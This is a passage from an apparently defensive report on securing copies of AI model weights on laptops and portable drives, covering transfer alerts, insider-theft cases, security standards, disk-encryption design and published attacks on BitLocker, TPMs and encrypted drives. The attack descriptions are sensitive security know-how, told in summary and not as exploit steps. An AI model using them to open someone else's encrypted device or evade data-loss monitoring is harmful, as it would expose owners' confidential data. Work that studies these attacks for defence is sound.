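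Alerts on large transfers are the last chance to catch someone while they are making a copy. A fast portable drive, writing at 1 GB a second, can receive 1 TB in about 17 minutes. The table compares that with the time needed over a connection that the organisation has limited to 10 MB a second.

| Material | Size | At 1 GB/s | At 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 fine-tuning examples | 200 MB | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
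| Model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| 1 TB model | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

If an alert goes off after the first 100 GB of a 1 TB copy, the security team has 15 minutes to read it, find out whether the copy is legitimate and stop it. Few teams are that quick at night. Smaller copies leave no time to react, so the software has to pause a large copy automatically until someone approves it. Slowing the connection gives people a day to react to a 1 TB copy, but it does not help with patient notes, which are too small to set off any alert based on size. For these, the system has to recognise the folder or the content. It should also add up transfers over weeks, since a thief can take a little each day.

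RAND also suggests planting bait, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to visit. Opening the copy triggers an alert. Many experts think this is ineffective, but it is cheap and does not depend on the size of the transfer.

### Two engineers accused of taking files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the trial evidence in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking and software of Google's AI data centres. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the pages to his own computer.

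According to the Justice Department's indictment, Google had badge readers, two-factor authentication, a check on every device that joined the network, and a data loss prevention system, which monitors transfers for confidential material. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports the allegation that Ding, the engineer, got past this last system by changing the format of the material before he uploaded it. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

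Google's investigators noticed a further upload in December 2023, prosecutors alleged, but Ding explained it away. Google's systems logged employees' file transfers, but the company uncovered the earlier uploads only after he had resigned, so the logs were useful only for establishing what had already gone. An alert tuned to the size of model weights would not have caught him either, because two thousand pages might come to 200 MB, spread over most of a year.

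A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

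Intel sued Jinfeng Luo, a former software engineer at the company, on 31 October 2025, but so far there are only Intel's allegations. It had told him on 7 July that he would lose his job on 31 July (reports disagree about whether this was in 2024 or 2025). Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Intel accuses him of moving nearly 18,000 files from his work accounts and laptop to network-attached storage, a box of drives that computers reach over a network.

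According to TechRadar's *An ex-Intel employee apparently stole thousands of secret files when he left*, Intel's controls blocked Luo from copying files about a week before he left, but he copied them to a storage device three days before his last day. Intel detected the transfer soon afterwards and spent months trying to reach him by phone, email and letter. If the allegations are true, Intel should have treated the blocked attempt as a warning and cut off his access that day, or arguably on the day it gave him notice. RAND cites a set of convictions for employee data theft from the US Department of Defense, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

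### What the standards require

Under the general security standards, organisations should control off-site copies, but they mostly decide for themselves whether a copy may leave the premises. In ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international catalogue of security controls, control 7.9 sets a broad duty to protect equipment away from the premises. Control 7.10 covers storage media from purchase to disposal and ties their handling to the sensitivity of their contents.

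CSF Tools' *MP* summarises the family of media controls in SP 800-53, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control MP-2 restricts access to chosen types of media to chosen people. MP-7 requires the organisation to restrict or ban certain types of media on certain systems, and to ban any portable drive that has no identifiable owner. Even the lowest of NIST's standard sets of controls includes both. Because MP-7 leaves the organisation to choose which media and systems to restrict, a developer could satisfy it while allowing weights on any drive with an identifiable owner.

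Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the unreleased weights of the most capable models, the code's security measures include a register of every device and location that holds them, and alerts when someone copies them to a device the developer does not manage.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, each of which selects controls and adds guidance for one kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The example controls include least privilege (giving people only the access they need) and preventing data from leaving the network. Further candidates include de-identification and using less personal information in training and research. None of these is a media control, probably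 because NIST assumes that organisations already apply its standard set for systems of moderate importance, which includes MP-2 and MP-7.

NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026 it changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed no draft newer than the January outline. The overlay for AI developers, the most likely place for rules about copies of weights, comes later in the series.

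## How disk encryption protects a laptop or portable drive

Once an organisation has approved a copy, it has to make sure that a thief who gets the device cannot read the data. Full-disk encryption does this well while the device is switched off, but it does nothing for a device that is already unlocked. Thieves can almost never realistically break AES itself, so the owner's main decisions are where to keep the key and what should release it.

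### One block of a weight file

When an engineer saves a fine-tuned model to an encrypted laptop, the program passes the unencrypted weights to the operating system. The file system picks free sectors on the disk, which are numbered units of storage, often 4,096 bytes long. A sector of that size holds 2,048 weights at two bytes each. Before the data reaches the disk, the encryption software divides each sector into 256 blocks of 16 bytes (eight weights) and encrypts every block. When a program later reads the file, the software decrypts the blocks on their way into memory.

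To the user, programs work as they would on an unencrypted disk. But the encryption protects only data stored on that disk. If an engineer copies a model to an unencrypted memory stick or uploads it to a website, the laptop decrypts the data first, and the new copy is readable.

Windows, macOS and most versions of Linux come with their own disk encryption systems: BitLocker, FileVault and LUKS. All three normally use XTS-AES, which combines AES with a value that depends on where the block is:

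C = E<sub>K1</sub>(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

T = E<sub>K2</sub>(s) ⊗ α<sup>j</sup>

P is the readable block and C is the encrypted one. E is AES encryption, K1 and K2 are the two halves of the disk key, s is the sector number, and j is the block's position within the sector, counting from 0. The operation ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ.

To get T, the software encrypts the sector number with K2 and doubles the result j times (the ⊗ α<sup>j</sup> in the formula), using arithmetic that keeps it at 128 bits. It combines T with the block, encrypts the result with K1 and combines T with it again. Decryption follows the same steps but uses AES decryption with K1. XTS-AES-256 needs a 512-bit key because the key has two 256-bit halves.

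Without T, identical blocks would look identical after encryption. Weight files can contain long runs of zeros, and a thief could see where these were without breaking AES. The sector number makes each block encrypt differently and takes up no extra space, because the disk already numbers its sectors. It also stops an attacker from moving blocks between sectors, since a block copied to another sector decrypts to garbage.

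However, writing the same data to the same place on the disk produces the same encrypted block each time. Someone who copies the encrypted disk in March and again in April can see which blocks have changed, though not what they contain. If they can also write to the disk, they can put back the March blocks, which will decrypt correctly. If the developer had corrected a faulty adapter in between, and the correction had overwritten the same sectors, this would restore the faulty adapter without any warning from the disk encryption.

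XTS-AES output is exactly as long as its input, so there is no room for a check value that would reveal a change. An attacker who flips a single encrypted bit can therefore turn a block of eight 16-bit weights into garbage, and the owner gets no warning.

The damage is likely to be obvious. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, random bits can represent numbers as large as 10<sup>38</sup>, whereas real weights are mostly well below 1. There is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the eight damaged weights is beyond ±10<sup>19</sup> or not a valid number, and a model with such a weight will usually produce nonsense. But if the damage affects only the weights for one rare word, users may not notice until that word comes up. To detect every change, the owner needs authenticated encryption or a signature, normally on the files themselves.

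### The chain of keys

Disk encryption software normally encrypts the disk with a randomly generated disk key, not the user's password, and stores that key in encrypted form. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* describes how this works in BitLocker. A second key, the volume master key, encrypts the disk key, and one or more "protectors" encrypt the master key. The default protectors are the TPM, which is the computer's security chip, and a recovery key for emergencies.

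This chain lets an owner change a PIN or password almost instantly, because the computer re-encrypts only one small key. Re-encrypting 1.56 TB of weights would take almost two hours on a portable drive that reads and writes at 460 megabytes a second. The chain also lets several people have their own passwords for the same drive.

Changing the password does not change the disk key. A former colleague who copied the drive while they had a valid password can still open that copy. They can also extract the disk key from the copy and, if they get hold of the drive again, read anything the owner has added since. An owner who suspects that someone has copied the drive in this way should re-encrypt all of it with a new disk key.

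The table compares how the three systems usually protect a computer's internal disk. The FileVault column describes Macs with Apple's own processors.

| | BitLocker | FileVault | LUKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the encrypted disk key is | On the disk | On the built-in storage | In a header on the disk |
| What protects it | The master key, which the TPM protects | The Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the main chip, together with the user's password | A key computed from a passphrase |
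| What releases it | A normal startup, plus a PIN if the owner requires one | The user's login password | The passphrase |
| Fallback | Recovery key | Recovery key | Any other passphrase the owner has added |
| If a thief moves the disk to another computer | The thief needs the recovery key | The data stays unreadable | The thief needs a passphrase |

Macs with Apple silicon or a T2 chip encrypt their built-in storage even when FileVault is off, but the Secure Enclave releases the key at startup without a password. Turning FileVault on makes the password necessary. BitLocker with the TPM alone also releases the key without a password, so it is closer to a Mac with FileVault off than to one with it on.

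LUKS in its basic form needs no special chip. A disk's owner can move it to a new computer and open it with the passphrase, but a thief who has copied the disk can guess passphrases on as many machines as they can afford. Linux users can also tie the key to a TPM.

A portable drive has to open on more than one computer, so it cannot depend on a chip inside one of them. BitLocker and macOS usually protect portable drives with a password instead, as LUKS does. An engineer who uses a short PIN on a laptop therefore needs a much longer password for a portable drive.

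### The TPM alone, or the TPM and a PIN

A TPM can seal a key, which means that it will decrypt the key only if the computer has started in the expected way. During startup, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM adds the hash to one of its registers, which are small stores of data inside the chip:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

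Software cannot set these registers to a value of its choice, so only the same pieces in the same order produce the expected values. If a thief starts the laptop with altered startup software, the values differ and the TPM does not release the key.

A thief might instead let the normal startup program run and then switch to another operating system. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* explains how BitLocker prevents this. The TPM releases the key only while a particular register contains 0. The startup program always changes that register to 1 before it hands control to an operating system, so the thief's system cannot get the key from the TPM.

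By default, BitLocker uses the TPM alone. The laptop starts up to the usual login screen without asking for anything, and the disk key is already in memory by then. This stops someone who takes out the disk and plugs it into another computer, and probably a casual thief. But the login password only stops people who try to get in through Windows. It does not protect the disk key, which a thief who has the laptop can try to get by attacking its memory or wiring.

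If the owner requires a PIN, the TPM releases the key only after the PIN is entered. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) describes an attack that captures the key as it travels from the TPM to the processor, but only if no PIN is required. Microsoft considers the TPM alone suitable against an attacker with little skill or limited physical access. Against a skilled attacker with plenty of time, it recommends adding a PIN, preferably one with letters as well as digits. A laptop that carries an unreleased model should have a PIN.

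PINs have drawbacks. People forget them and then have to get the recovery key from their support team. Administrators cannot easily update a machine overnight if someone has to type a PIN each time it restarts. BitLocker can skip the PIN on a computer with a wired connection to a suitable company server, which helps with office desktops but not with a laptop in a hotel.

A PIN also doesn't protect a laptop that is asleep. Sleep keeps the disk key in memory along with running programs, and BitLocker does not require the PIN again when the laptop wakes. If the engineer who left a sleeping laptop on the train had set a PIN, it would have made no difference until the battery ran out or somebody restarted the laptop.

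Hibernation is safer than sleep because Windows saves the contents of memory to the encrypted disk and switches the laptop off, so the next person to turn it on has to enter the PIN. Microsoft therefore recommends disabling sleep on machines that need strong protection, and shutting them down or hibernating them before they leave an authorised user's control. Windows does not do this by default. If the laptop relies on the TPM alone, hibernation adds much less protection, since the TPM will release the key to whoever turns the laptop on.

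### How long a PIN or passphrase holds out

A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so its strength comes from the TPM's limit on guesses. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, Windows sets a current TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and to forget one of them every 10 minutes. A thief gets 32 guesses straight away and then one every 10 minutes, or 144 a day. Trying every PIN would take:

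(1,000,000 − 32) ÷ 144 ≈ 6,944 days, or about 19 years

On average the thief would need half that time. The chance of finding a random PIN is about 0.4 per cent in the first month and 5 per cent in the first year. The thief may have to leave the laptop switched on throughout, because Windows does not require the TPM to lower its count of wrong guesses while the power is off.

These odds assume a random PIN, but many people choose a date. A century contains 36,525 dates, and a thief could try them all in just over eight months. The first 32 guesses would also cover the most popular PINs, such as 123456. Six random characters, drawn from the lower-case letters and digits, would be far stronger, because trying all of the about 2.2 billion combinations at the same rate would take 41,000 years.

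Windows used to allow four-digit PINs with a stricter limit on guesses. After 32 guesses, the TPM could be set to accept only one more every two hours, and Microsoft calculates that a thief would need a little over two years to try every four-digit PIN. The current rule allows guesses twelve times as often but requires at least six characters, so a random PIN of the minimum length lasts about eight times as long.

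A portable drive with software encryption has no chip to limit password guesses, so a thief can copy the drive and try passwords on other machines without being locked out. To slow this down, the software turns the password into a key using a deliberately slow calculation called a key-derivation function. LUKS2, the current version of LUKS, normally uses Argon2id, which can take a second or more and up to about 1 GB of memory per guess. The delay is brief for an owner opening the drive, but a thief must repeat the calculation for every guess.

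Suppose the owner picks six words at random from a list of 7,776, a common size because five rolls of a die select one word. The number of possible passphrases is:

7,776<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>

If each guess takes one second and 1 GB of memory, an attacker needs about a million gigabytes of memory to make a million guesses a second. Only a very large organisation could devote that much memory to one drive, and trying every passphrase at that rate would still take 7 billion years.

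At the same speed, the attacker could try every password of eight random lower-case letters in about two and a half days. The slow function helps, but most of the strength comes from the random words. Even if the software used a fast function and the attacker could make a trillion guesses a second, the six words would take up to 7,000 years to guess. A sentence from a well-known song might be just as long, but it would be easier to guess because attackers try those first.

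### Who does the encrypting

With BitLocker or LUKS, the computer normally encrypts the data before sending it to the disk. A self-encrypting drive has its own chip that encrypts everything written to the drive. With an ordinary self-encrypting drive, the user types a password on the computer, which passes it to the drive. A keypad drive has its own buttons for entering a PIN, so the computer never receives the PIN.

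A keypad drive is convenient for carrying weights into an air-gapped network because, once the user has entered the PIN, it works like an ordinary drive and needs no extra software on the computer there. Many keypad drives also destroy their key after a set number of wrong attempts. If a drive allows ten attempts at a random eight-digit PIN, a thief has a one in ten million chance of guessing it. But ten wrong guesses by a curious colleague would also destroy the copy, so it should never be the only one.

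The user has to trust the manufacturer, because the drive's internal software is usually secret. The user cannot tell from the outside whether the chip generated a random key or whether the drive needs the PIN to recover it. A drive that encrypted nothing and only blocked access without the PIN would behave the same way in everyday use. Some products have failed in similar ways.

A software container is an encrypted file that opens as if it were a separate drive. An owner can create one on any ordinary drive with a program such as VeraCrypt. VeraCrypt's code is public, so independent experts can check it, and if they find a fault, the owner can update the program without buying new hardware. But every computer that opens the container needs compatible software, which may be hard to install on an air-gapped network, and the user has to type the passphrase on a computer that might be recording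 it.

A container also protects only what is inside it. When a user opens a model from a container, the computer may write parts of the model to temporary files on its own disk, and these files remain after the user closes the container. The computer's disk therefore needs encryption too.

Neither a keypad drive nor an encrypted container protects an unlocked drive from the computer it is connected to. For a drive that will be used with many unfamiliar computers, a keypad is probably the better choice, because those computers never receive the secret that unlocks it. A container suits an owner who controls both computers and does not want to depend on one manufacturer's unpublished code.

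BitLocker now has an option between these designs, in which dedicated hardware on supported computers does the encryption instead of the main processor. At first, only Intel vPro systems with Core Ultra Series 3 processors supported it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft wants to fix BitLocker's slowdown with hardware acceleration*. TechSpot also reports Microsoft's claim that this makes an encrypted disk as fast as an unencrypted one, which would be useful for loading large weight files.

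The feature requires XTS-AES-256. Microsoft warns that Windows will not use the feature if a company's policy requires a method that the hardware does not support, such as the older AES-CBC. An organisation that still has such a policy could buy new laptops without getting the benefit.

### What a FIPS certificate covers

Makers of encrypted drives often advertise a FIPS certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which can be chips, whole drives or software. An independent laboratory checks that the module's approved methods give correct results, that it tests itself, and that it generates, protects and erases keys properly. From the second of the standard's four levels upwards, a hardware module must show signs if someone has tampered with it. At level 3 it must also respond to some kinds of tampering, for instance by erasing its keys when someone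 opens the case.

The standard replaces FIPS 140-2 and keeps its four levels. According to Encryption Consulting, the additions include testing at the higher levels against non-invasive attacks, in which someone learns about a key without opening the module, perhaps by measuring its power use.

A certificate is good evidence that a specific version of a module encrypts properly, but it covers nothing outside the module's boundary, so the buyer still has to judge the rest of the product. It does not show that the owner chose a good PIN or stored the recovery key safely. A Windows laptop can use the same validated encryption with or without a PIN, but it resists a skilled thief much better with one. After an update, a product may be running a version that no laboratory has tested.

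NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems. Under its schedule, every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate then moves to a Historical List. Drives that use these modules will keep working. However, Allison, whose employer sells validated software, notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases. He also warns US defence contractors that relying on historical certificates could weaken their position in an audit.

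For US federal agencies, NIST treats encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection, but a thief still cannot read a well-made VeraCrypt container that lacks validation. A private developer can reasonably keep using a sound drive with a historical certificate, but a supplier to the US government may have to replace the drive.

Replacements can take a long time to get through testing. In March 2026, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) listed several of Apricorn's Aegis modules as under test for FIPS 140-3, including one for the Aegis Secure Key 3.0 that had been on the list for 16 months. After the laboratory finishes, the module still needs an official review, where the reviewers, the laboratory or the manufacturer may cause delays, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. A module under test or review is not yet validated, so a buyer who needs a certificate should look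 for the exact model and version on the list of validated modules.

### Two layers for classified data

An owner who does not want to depend on a single encryption product can use two. In *Capability Packages*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announces version 5.1.0, dated March 2026, of its rules for protecting classified data at rest with commercial products. The rules require two independent layers of encryption. The outer layer encrypts data that the inner layer has already encrypted, so a thief has to defeat both.

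The benefit of a second layer of encryption depends on how independent the two layers are. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, but it remains 1 in 100 if both products use the same faulty code. Using the same password for both layers also removes much of the benefit, since anyone who films the owner typing it can open both.

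The March version adds a design that uses software full-disk encryption for both layers. This should make two layers possible on laptops without a suitable self-encrypting drive. But both programs run on the same computer, so malware that takes it over could capture both passwords. A self-encrypting drive with an inner layer of software encryption seems safer in this respect, especially if the user enters the drive's PIN on a keypad. NSA has also expanded an optional feature that restricts access based on the device's location.

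The rules include a use case that applies the two layers to removable media. A developer outside government could do something similar by putting a software-encrypted container on a keypad drive. A thief would then have to get past the drive's chip and guess the container's passphrase to read a 140 GB model stored inside. The sender should give the recipient the PIN and the passphrase separately from the drive, and preferably from each other.

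Two layers also double the ways to lose access. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone forgets each secret, the chance of losing the data is about 2 per cent. That matters little for a copy of weights that the developer still has on its servers, but a survey crew could lose its only recording.

The lost-and-found use case covers devices that leave their holder's control and are later recovered. Two layers of encryption may have kept the data secret, but whoever had the device could have altered it to record passwords at the next login. The owner should therefore have it examined before anyone types a password into it. If the developer has another copy of the weights, it is usually simpler never to unlock the device again.

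## How encrypted laptops and drives have been opened

Attackers have opened many encrypted laptops and drives without breaking AES. They have taken the key from a computer's wiring or memory, guessed a short PIN, exploited mistakes in the startup software, or got a spare key from someone who kept one. What they need depends mostly on whether the device is off, asleep, locked but running, or unlocked.

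### Switched off: the YellowKey flaw

Windows comes with a recovery environment, a small second copy of Windows for repairing the main one. Repairs may require reading the encrypted disk, so on a laptop that relies on the TPM alone, the TPM releases the key without a password. Two safeguards normally keep a thief from exploiting this. BitLocker checks a hash of the recovery environment's file and discards the key if the file has changed, and the recovery environment shows only a menu of repair tools.

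In May 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published YellowKey, a way round both safeguards. The attacker needs a USB stick with specially prepared files and a few minutes with the laptop. According to iTnews' *USB stick opens Windows BitLocker drives in new zero-day*, the files make the recovery environment open a command prompt instead of its menu, with the disk already unlocked. The attacker can then copy everything on the disk. Passware, which sells tools for opening encrypted devices, explains in Forensic Focus' *BitLocker Decryption Today* that the hash still matches because the attack doesn't change the file that BitLocker checks.

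Two independent researchers, Will Dormann and Kevin Beaumont, confirmed that YellowKey works. It may not work on every laptop, though. Passware warns that the command prompt sometimes appears while the disk stays locked. YellowKey also cannot open a password-protected portable drive, because no TPM holds its key.

Blocking the USB ports is not enough to stop this attack, because the attacker can also put the files on a part of the laptop's own disk that BitLocker leaves unencrypted, according to the firmware security company Eclypsium (2026). A password on the firmware settings does not help either.

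Microsoft published an advisory on CVE-2026-45585 on 19 May. *Windows BitLocker Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "Important" and exploitation "more likely". It recommends that organisations consider a temporary fix if, for example, their employees take work devices home or on business trips. The fix is a script that stops the faulty program from running when the recovery environment starts. On 9 June, Microsoft released a security update that closes the flaw (*Mitigation guidance updated with a new script for CVE-2026-45585*, 2026). Organisations that had already run the script did not need to undo it.

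The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2026) gives the first safe build of each affected version:

| Windows version | First build with the fix |
|---|---|
| Windows 11, 24H2 | 26100.8655 |
| Windows 11, 25H2 | 26200.8655 |
| Windows 11, 26H1 | 28000.2269 |
| Windows Server 2025 | 26100.32995 |

Early reports, including those from iTnews and Eclypsium, also named Windows Server 2022, but Microsoft does not list it as affected.

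The update protects only the laptops on which it is installed. A laptop stolen in May is still exposed because the thief has no reason to update it, and so is one that has been in a drawer since then.

Microsoft and Dormann agree that the published version of YellowKey does not work if the laptop requires a startup PIN. Nightmare Eclipse claims to have built another version that gets past the PIN, but declined to publish it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated one in public since, so outsiders cannot tell whether the June update would block it.

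Nightmare Eclipse also suggested that Microsoft had put the flaw there deliberately, arguing that the faulty component also exists in ordinary Windows, under the same name, but without the feature that causes the problem. Okemwa (2026) repeated the accusation in the headline *Windows 11’s June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor*. Forgotten test code would explain the difference just as well, and there is little other evidence for the accusation.

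### Related flaws in Windows startup

Microsoft's own researchers, including Alon Leviev, had found four flaws in the recovery environment a year earlier. Microsoft patched them in July 2025, and Leviev explained them at a conference that December. According to Eclypsium, the flaws let an attacker run commands, start an untrusted recovery system or decrypt the disk without logging in. They affected Windows 10, Windows 11 and the server versions from 2016 to 2025, a much wider range than YellowKey did.

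The July patch did not fully solve the problem. Fakti.bg's *Serious Microsoft Security Breach* reports that the security company Intrinsec opened BitLocker disks on patched Windows 11 computers in under five minutes by starting the computers with an older Microsoft startup program that still had one of the flaws. Secure Boot, a firmware feature that only allows signed startup programs, checks a program's signature but not its age. Most computers still trust the certificate behind the old signature, and Microsoft cannot withdraw it abruptly without blocking much legitimate software.

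A startup PIN stops this attack. So does Microsoft update KB5025885, which moves a computer to a newer certificate, but only if administrators complete the whole move. The update also protects against bitpixie, an earlier attack that exploited a startup program's failure to erase the disk's master key from memory after a failed start.

In June 2026, Nightmare Eclipse published another attack through the recovery environment, called GreatXML. According to @IT's *BitLockerに“裏口”発見 わずか4時間で見つかった回避手法が波紋* (2026), the attack requires either that the laptop has at some point run an offline scan with Microsoft's antivirus program or that the attacker can start the recovery environment in the state used for such a scan. @IT advised administrators to watch for a fix.

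Patches block these attacks one at a time, usually after somebody has published them. A PIN is a better defence because it stops the TPM from releasing the key before the user has proved who they are, which all these attacks rely on.

### Intercepted keys and guessed PINs

In some laptops, the TPM is a separate chip. If such a laptop has no PIN, its disk's master key can travel unencrypted along the wires to the processor at every startup, and an attacker who opens the case can record it. Eclypsium reports that the security firm Dolos Group did this in under 30 minutes in 2021. In 2024, a researcher known as Stacksmashing did it in about 43 seconds with a four-dollar device.

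Many newer laptops avoid the exposed wires by running the TPM inside the processor. But this kind of TPM has no permanent storage of its own, so it keeps its records, including the count of wrong PIN guesses, on a memory chip on the motherboard. The records are encrypted, so an attacker cannot read or edit them but can save a copy and restore it later. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) used this in *Hello Again* to erase wrong guesses from the count.

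Newer computers guard against old copies of saved records with a counter in the memory chip that only goes up. The processor rejects records that do not match the counter. Researchers defeated this defence by briefly disturbing the power supply of memory chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, which made the chips leak the key that authenticates the counter. They also exploited AMD's firmware, which never checks that the counter has gone up. Two AMD desktops had no such counter and accepted an old copy.

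On a Framework Laptop 13 with an Intel processor and a Winbond chip, the team got 32 fresh guesses at the BitLocker PIN after every restart, or about 34 a minute. At that rate, the times to try every PIN shrink dramatically:

| PIN | With the TPM's limit | With the limit defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Any date in a century | 8 months | 18 hours |
| 6 random digits | 19 years | 20 days |
| 8 random digits | 1,900 years | 6 years |
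| 6 random lower-case letters and digits | 41,000 years | 120 years |

The team calculated the 20 days from its measured speed. In the demonstration, the team started 236 guesses away from the right PIN and reached it in just under seven minutes. It described its equipment as rudimentary. If someone made the equipment ten times faster, an eight-digit PIN would last less than seven months, but a passcode of six random letters and digits would still last about 12 years.

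This attack requires custom electronics and days or weeks with the opened laptop. It therefore suits a thief who keeps the laptop much better than someone who has an hour alone with it in a hotel room.

AMD plans to release firmware fixes between November 2026 and February 2027, according to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026), but each computer maker then has to pass them on to its customers. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* reports that Winbond is considering a change to its chips but has given no date. Intel replied that the research did not show a flaw in any Intel component. That is fair, but Intel's firmware also sends the Winbond chip the same value at every startup, which is why the team had to extract the key only once. The researchers advise adding at least two digits to a PIN, though adding letters is better.

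Passware sells software that it claims can extract keys from the TPMs of a broad range of devices within minutes and, in some cases, recover a PIN. Its advertising gives no success rates, so the claim is hard to judge. But commercial tools do make such attacks available to people who could never have developed them.

### Tampering with an unattended laptop

An attacker can also alter a laptop, leave it where it was and let the owner unlock it. The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska called this the "evil maid" attack in 2009, after a hotel maid who has a few minutes alone with a guest's laptop. She demonstrated it on TrueCrypt, the predecessor of VeraCrypt. The program that asks for the passphrase has to be unencrypted because it runs before the disk can be decrypted. Her attack replaced that program with one that also recorded the passphrase. The attacker usually needs access twice, first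 to make the change and then to collect the passphrase and the data.

A TPM makes this harder because it withholds the key if someone has changed the startup software. BitLocker then asks for the recovery key. An owner who sees that request after leaving a laptop in a hotel room should suspect tampering and not type the recovery key. But the warning may come too late, because a false PIN screen could record the PIN before the real check fails. A recorder wired to the keyboard would not trigger the warning, because it does not change the startup software.

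Eclypsium recommends tamper-evident seals for laptops that hold valuable material. A seal can show that someone has opened the case if the owner checks it every time, but it does not protect against a hidden camera pointed at the keyboard. The best defence is to keep the laptop within reach. If that isn't possible, it is safer to travel with a laptop that holds nothing of value.

### Drives that do their own encryption

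In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel tested whether data on drives with built-in encryption can be recovered without the password. They extracted and analysed the drives' internal software, which manufacturers do not publish. Their first results, from November 2018, covered seven models: the Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300, and the Samsung 840 EVO, 850 EVO, portable T3 and portable T5.

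On several models, including both portable ones, the password had no mathematical connection to the disk key. The drive compared the password with a stored value and, if they matched, used a key that it could have used without the password. Someone who altered the drive's software to skip the comparison could read everything on the drive. On the 840 EVO and 850 EVO, the protection depended on the settings.

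The flaws also affected many people who thought they were using BitLocker's encryption. At the time, BitLocker relied by default on the drive's own encryption if the drive advertised it. In 2019 Microsoft changed the default to software encryption. Crucial released new firmware. Samsung did the same for its portable drives, but advised owners of its internal drives to use software encryption.

Seven models from two manufacturers are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and all of them are now old. The finding remains relevant because owners had no way to notice the faults. The faulty drives prompted for a password and rejected wrong ones, just as a sound drive would.

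In *Hacking Some More Secure USB Flash Drives* (2022), Matthias Deeg of the German security company SySS described comparable faults in four Verbatim drives, two with keypads and two with fingerprint readers. On the keypad models, an attacker could copy data from the drive and test PINs against it on another computer, with no limit on guesses. On the drives themselves, the advertised lock after 20 wrong attempts did not work. On the fingerprint models, an undocumented command returned the password.

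All four drives also used AES in ECB mode, which, unlike XTS, does not hide repeated blocks such as long runs of zeros.

The buyer of a keypad drive cannot easily check whether its limit on guesses works. A software-encrypted container inside the drive keeps the weights secret even if the limit fails.

### Recovery keys held by someone else

A recovery key opens a BitLocker disk on any computer, without the TPM or the PIN. Windows often saves this key to the owner's Microsoft account, and employers usually keep the keys of work laptops in a central directory. These copies save a lot of data when people forget their PINs, but anyone who can get the key from Microsoft or the employer can open the disk.

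Forbes reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops. Investigators in Guam had obtained a warrant in a case about suspected fraud in a pandemic unemployment scheme. Microsoft told Forbes that it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year and often cannot help because the user never stored a key with the company.

Twenty requests a year is very few for a system on more than a billion computers, so courts will rarely be the main threat to a copy of model weights. A criminal who takes over the owner's Microsoft account, or a colleague who deceives the help desk, can get the same key without a warrant. An organisation should limit who can look up recovery keys and log every request. Someone who removes a key from Microsoft's servers should also generate a new one, because the old key still opens the disk after it is deleted from the account.

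### Asleep: keys left in memory

A sleeping laptop still has its disk key in memory. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) showed that memory chips keep their contents for seconds after losing power at normal temperature, and much longer when cold. At about −50 °C, fewer than 1 per cent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power, which was long enough to move the chips to another computer and search them for keys.

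The team opened disks encrypted with BitLocker, FileVault, TrueCrypt and the Linux system that LUKS uses. They could correct a few wrong bits because AES software normally calculates the material for each round from the main key and stores it next to that key, which makes the data redundant.

Later hardware has made cold boot attacks harder. Many thin laptops have memory soldered to the motherboard, so an attacker cannot easily remove it. Processors also began to scramble data before storing it in memory, mainly for electrical reasons. But scrambling is much weaker than encryption, and Yitbarek and colleagues recovered keys from scrambled DDR4 memory in *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot* (2017). Some newer processors can encrypt all memory with a key that stays inside the processor, which protects the data if someone removes the chips.

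Many computers also wipe their memory when they restart after an unexpected loss of power. Olle Segerdahl and Pasi Saarinen of the security company F-Secure showed in 2018 that an attacker with access to the hardware could turn this off.

Shutting the laptop down or hibernating it prevents the attack, provided that it also requires a PIN at startup.

### Locked but running

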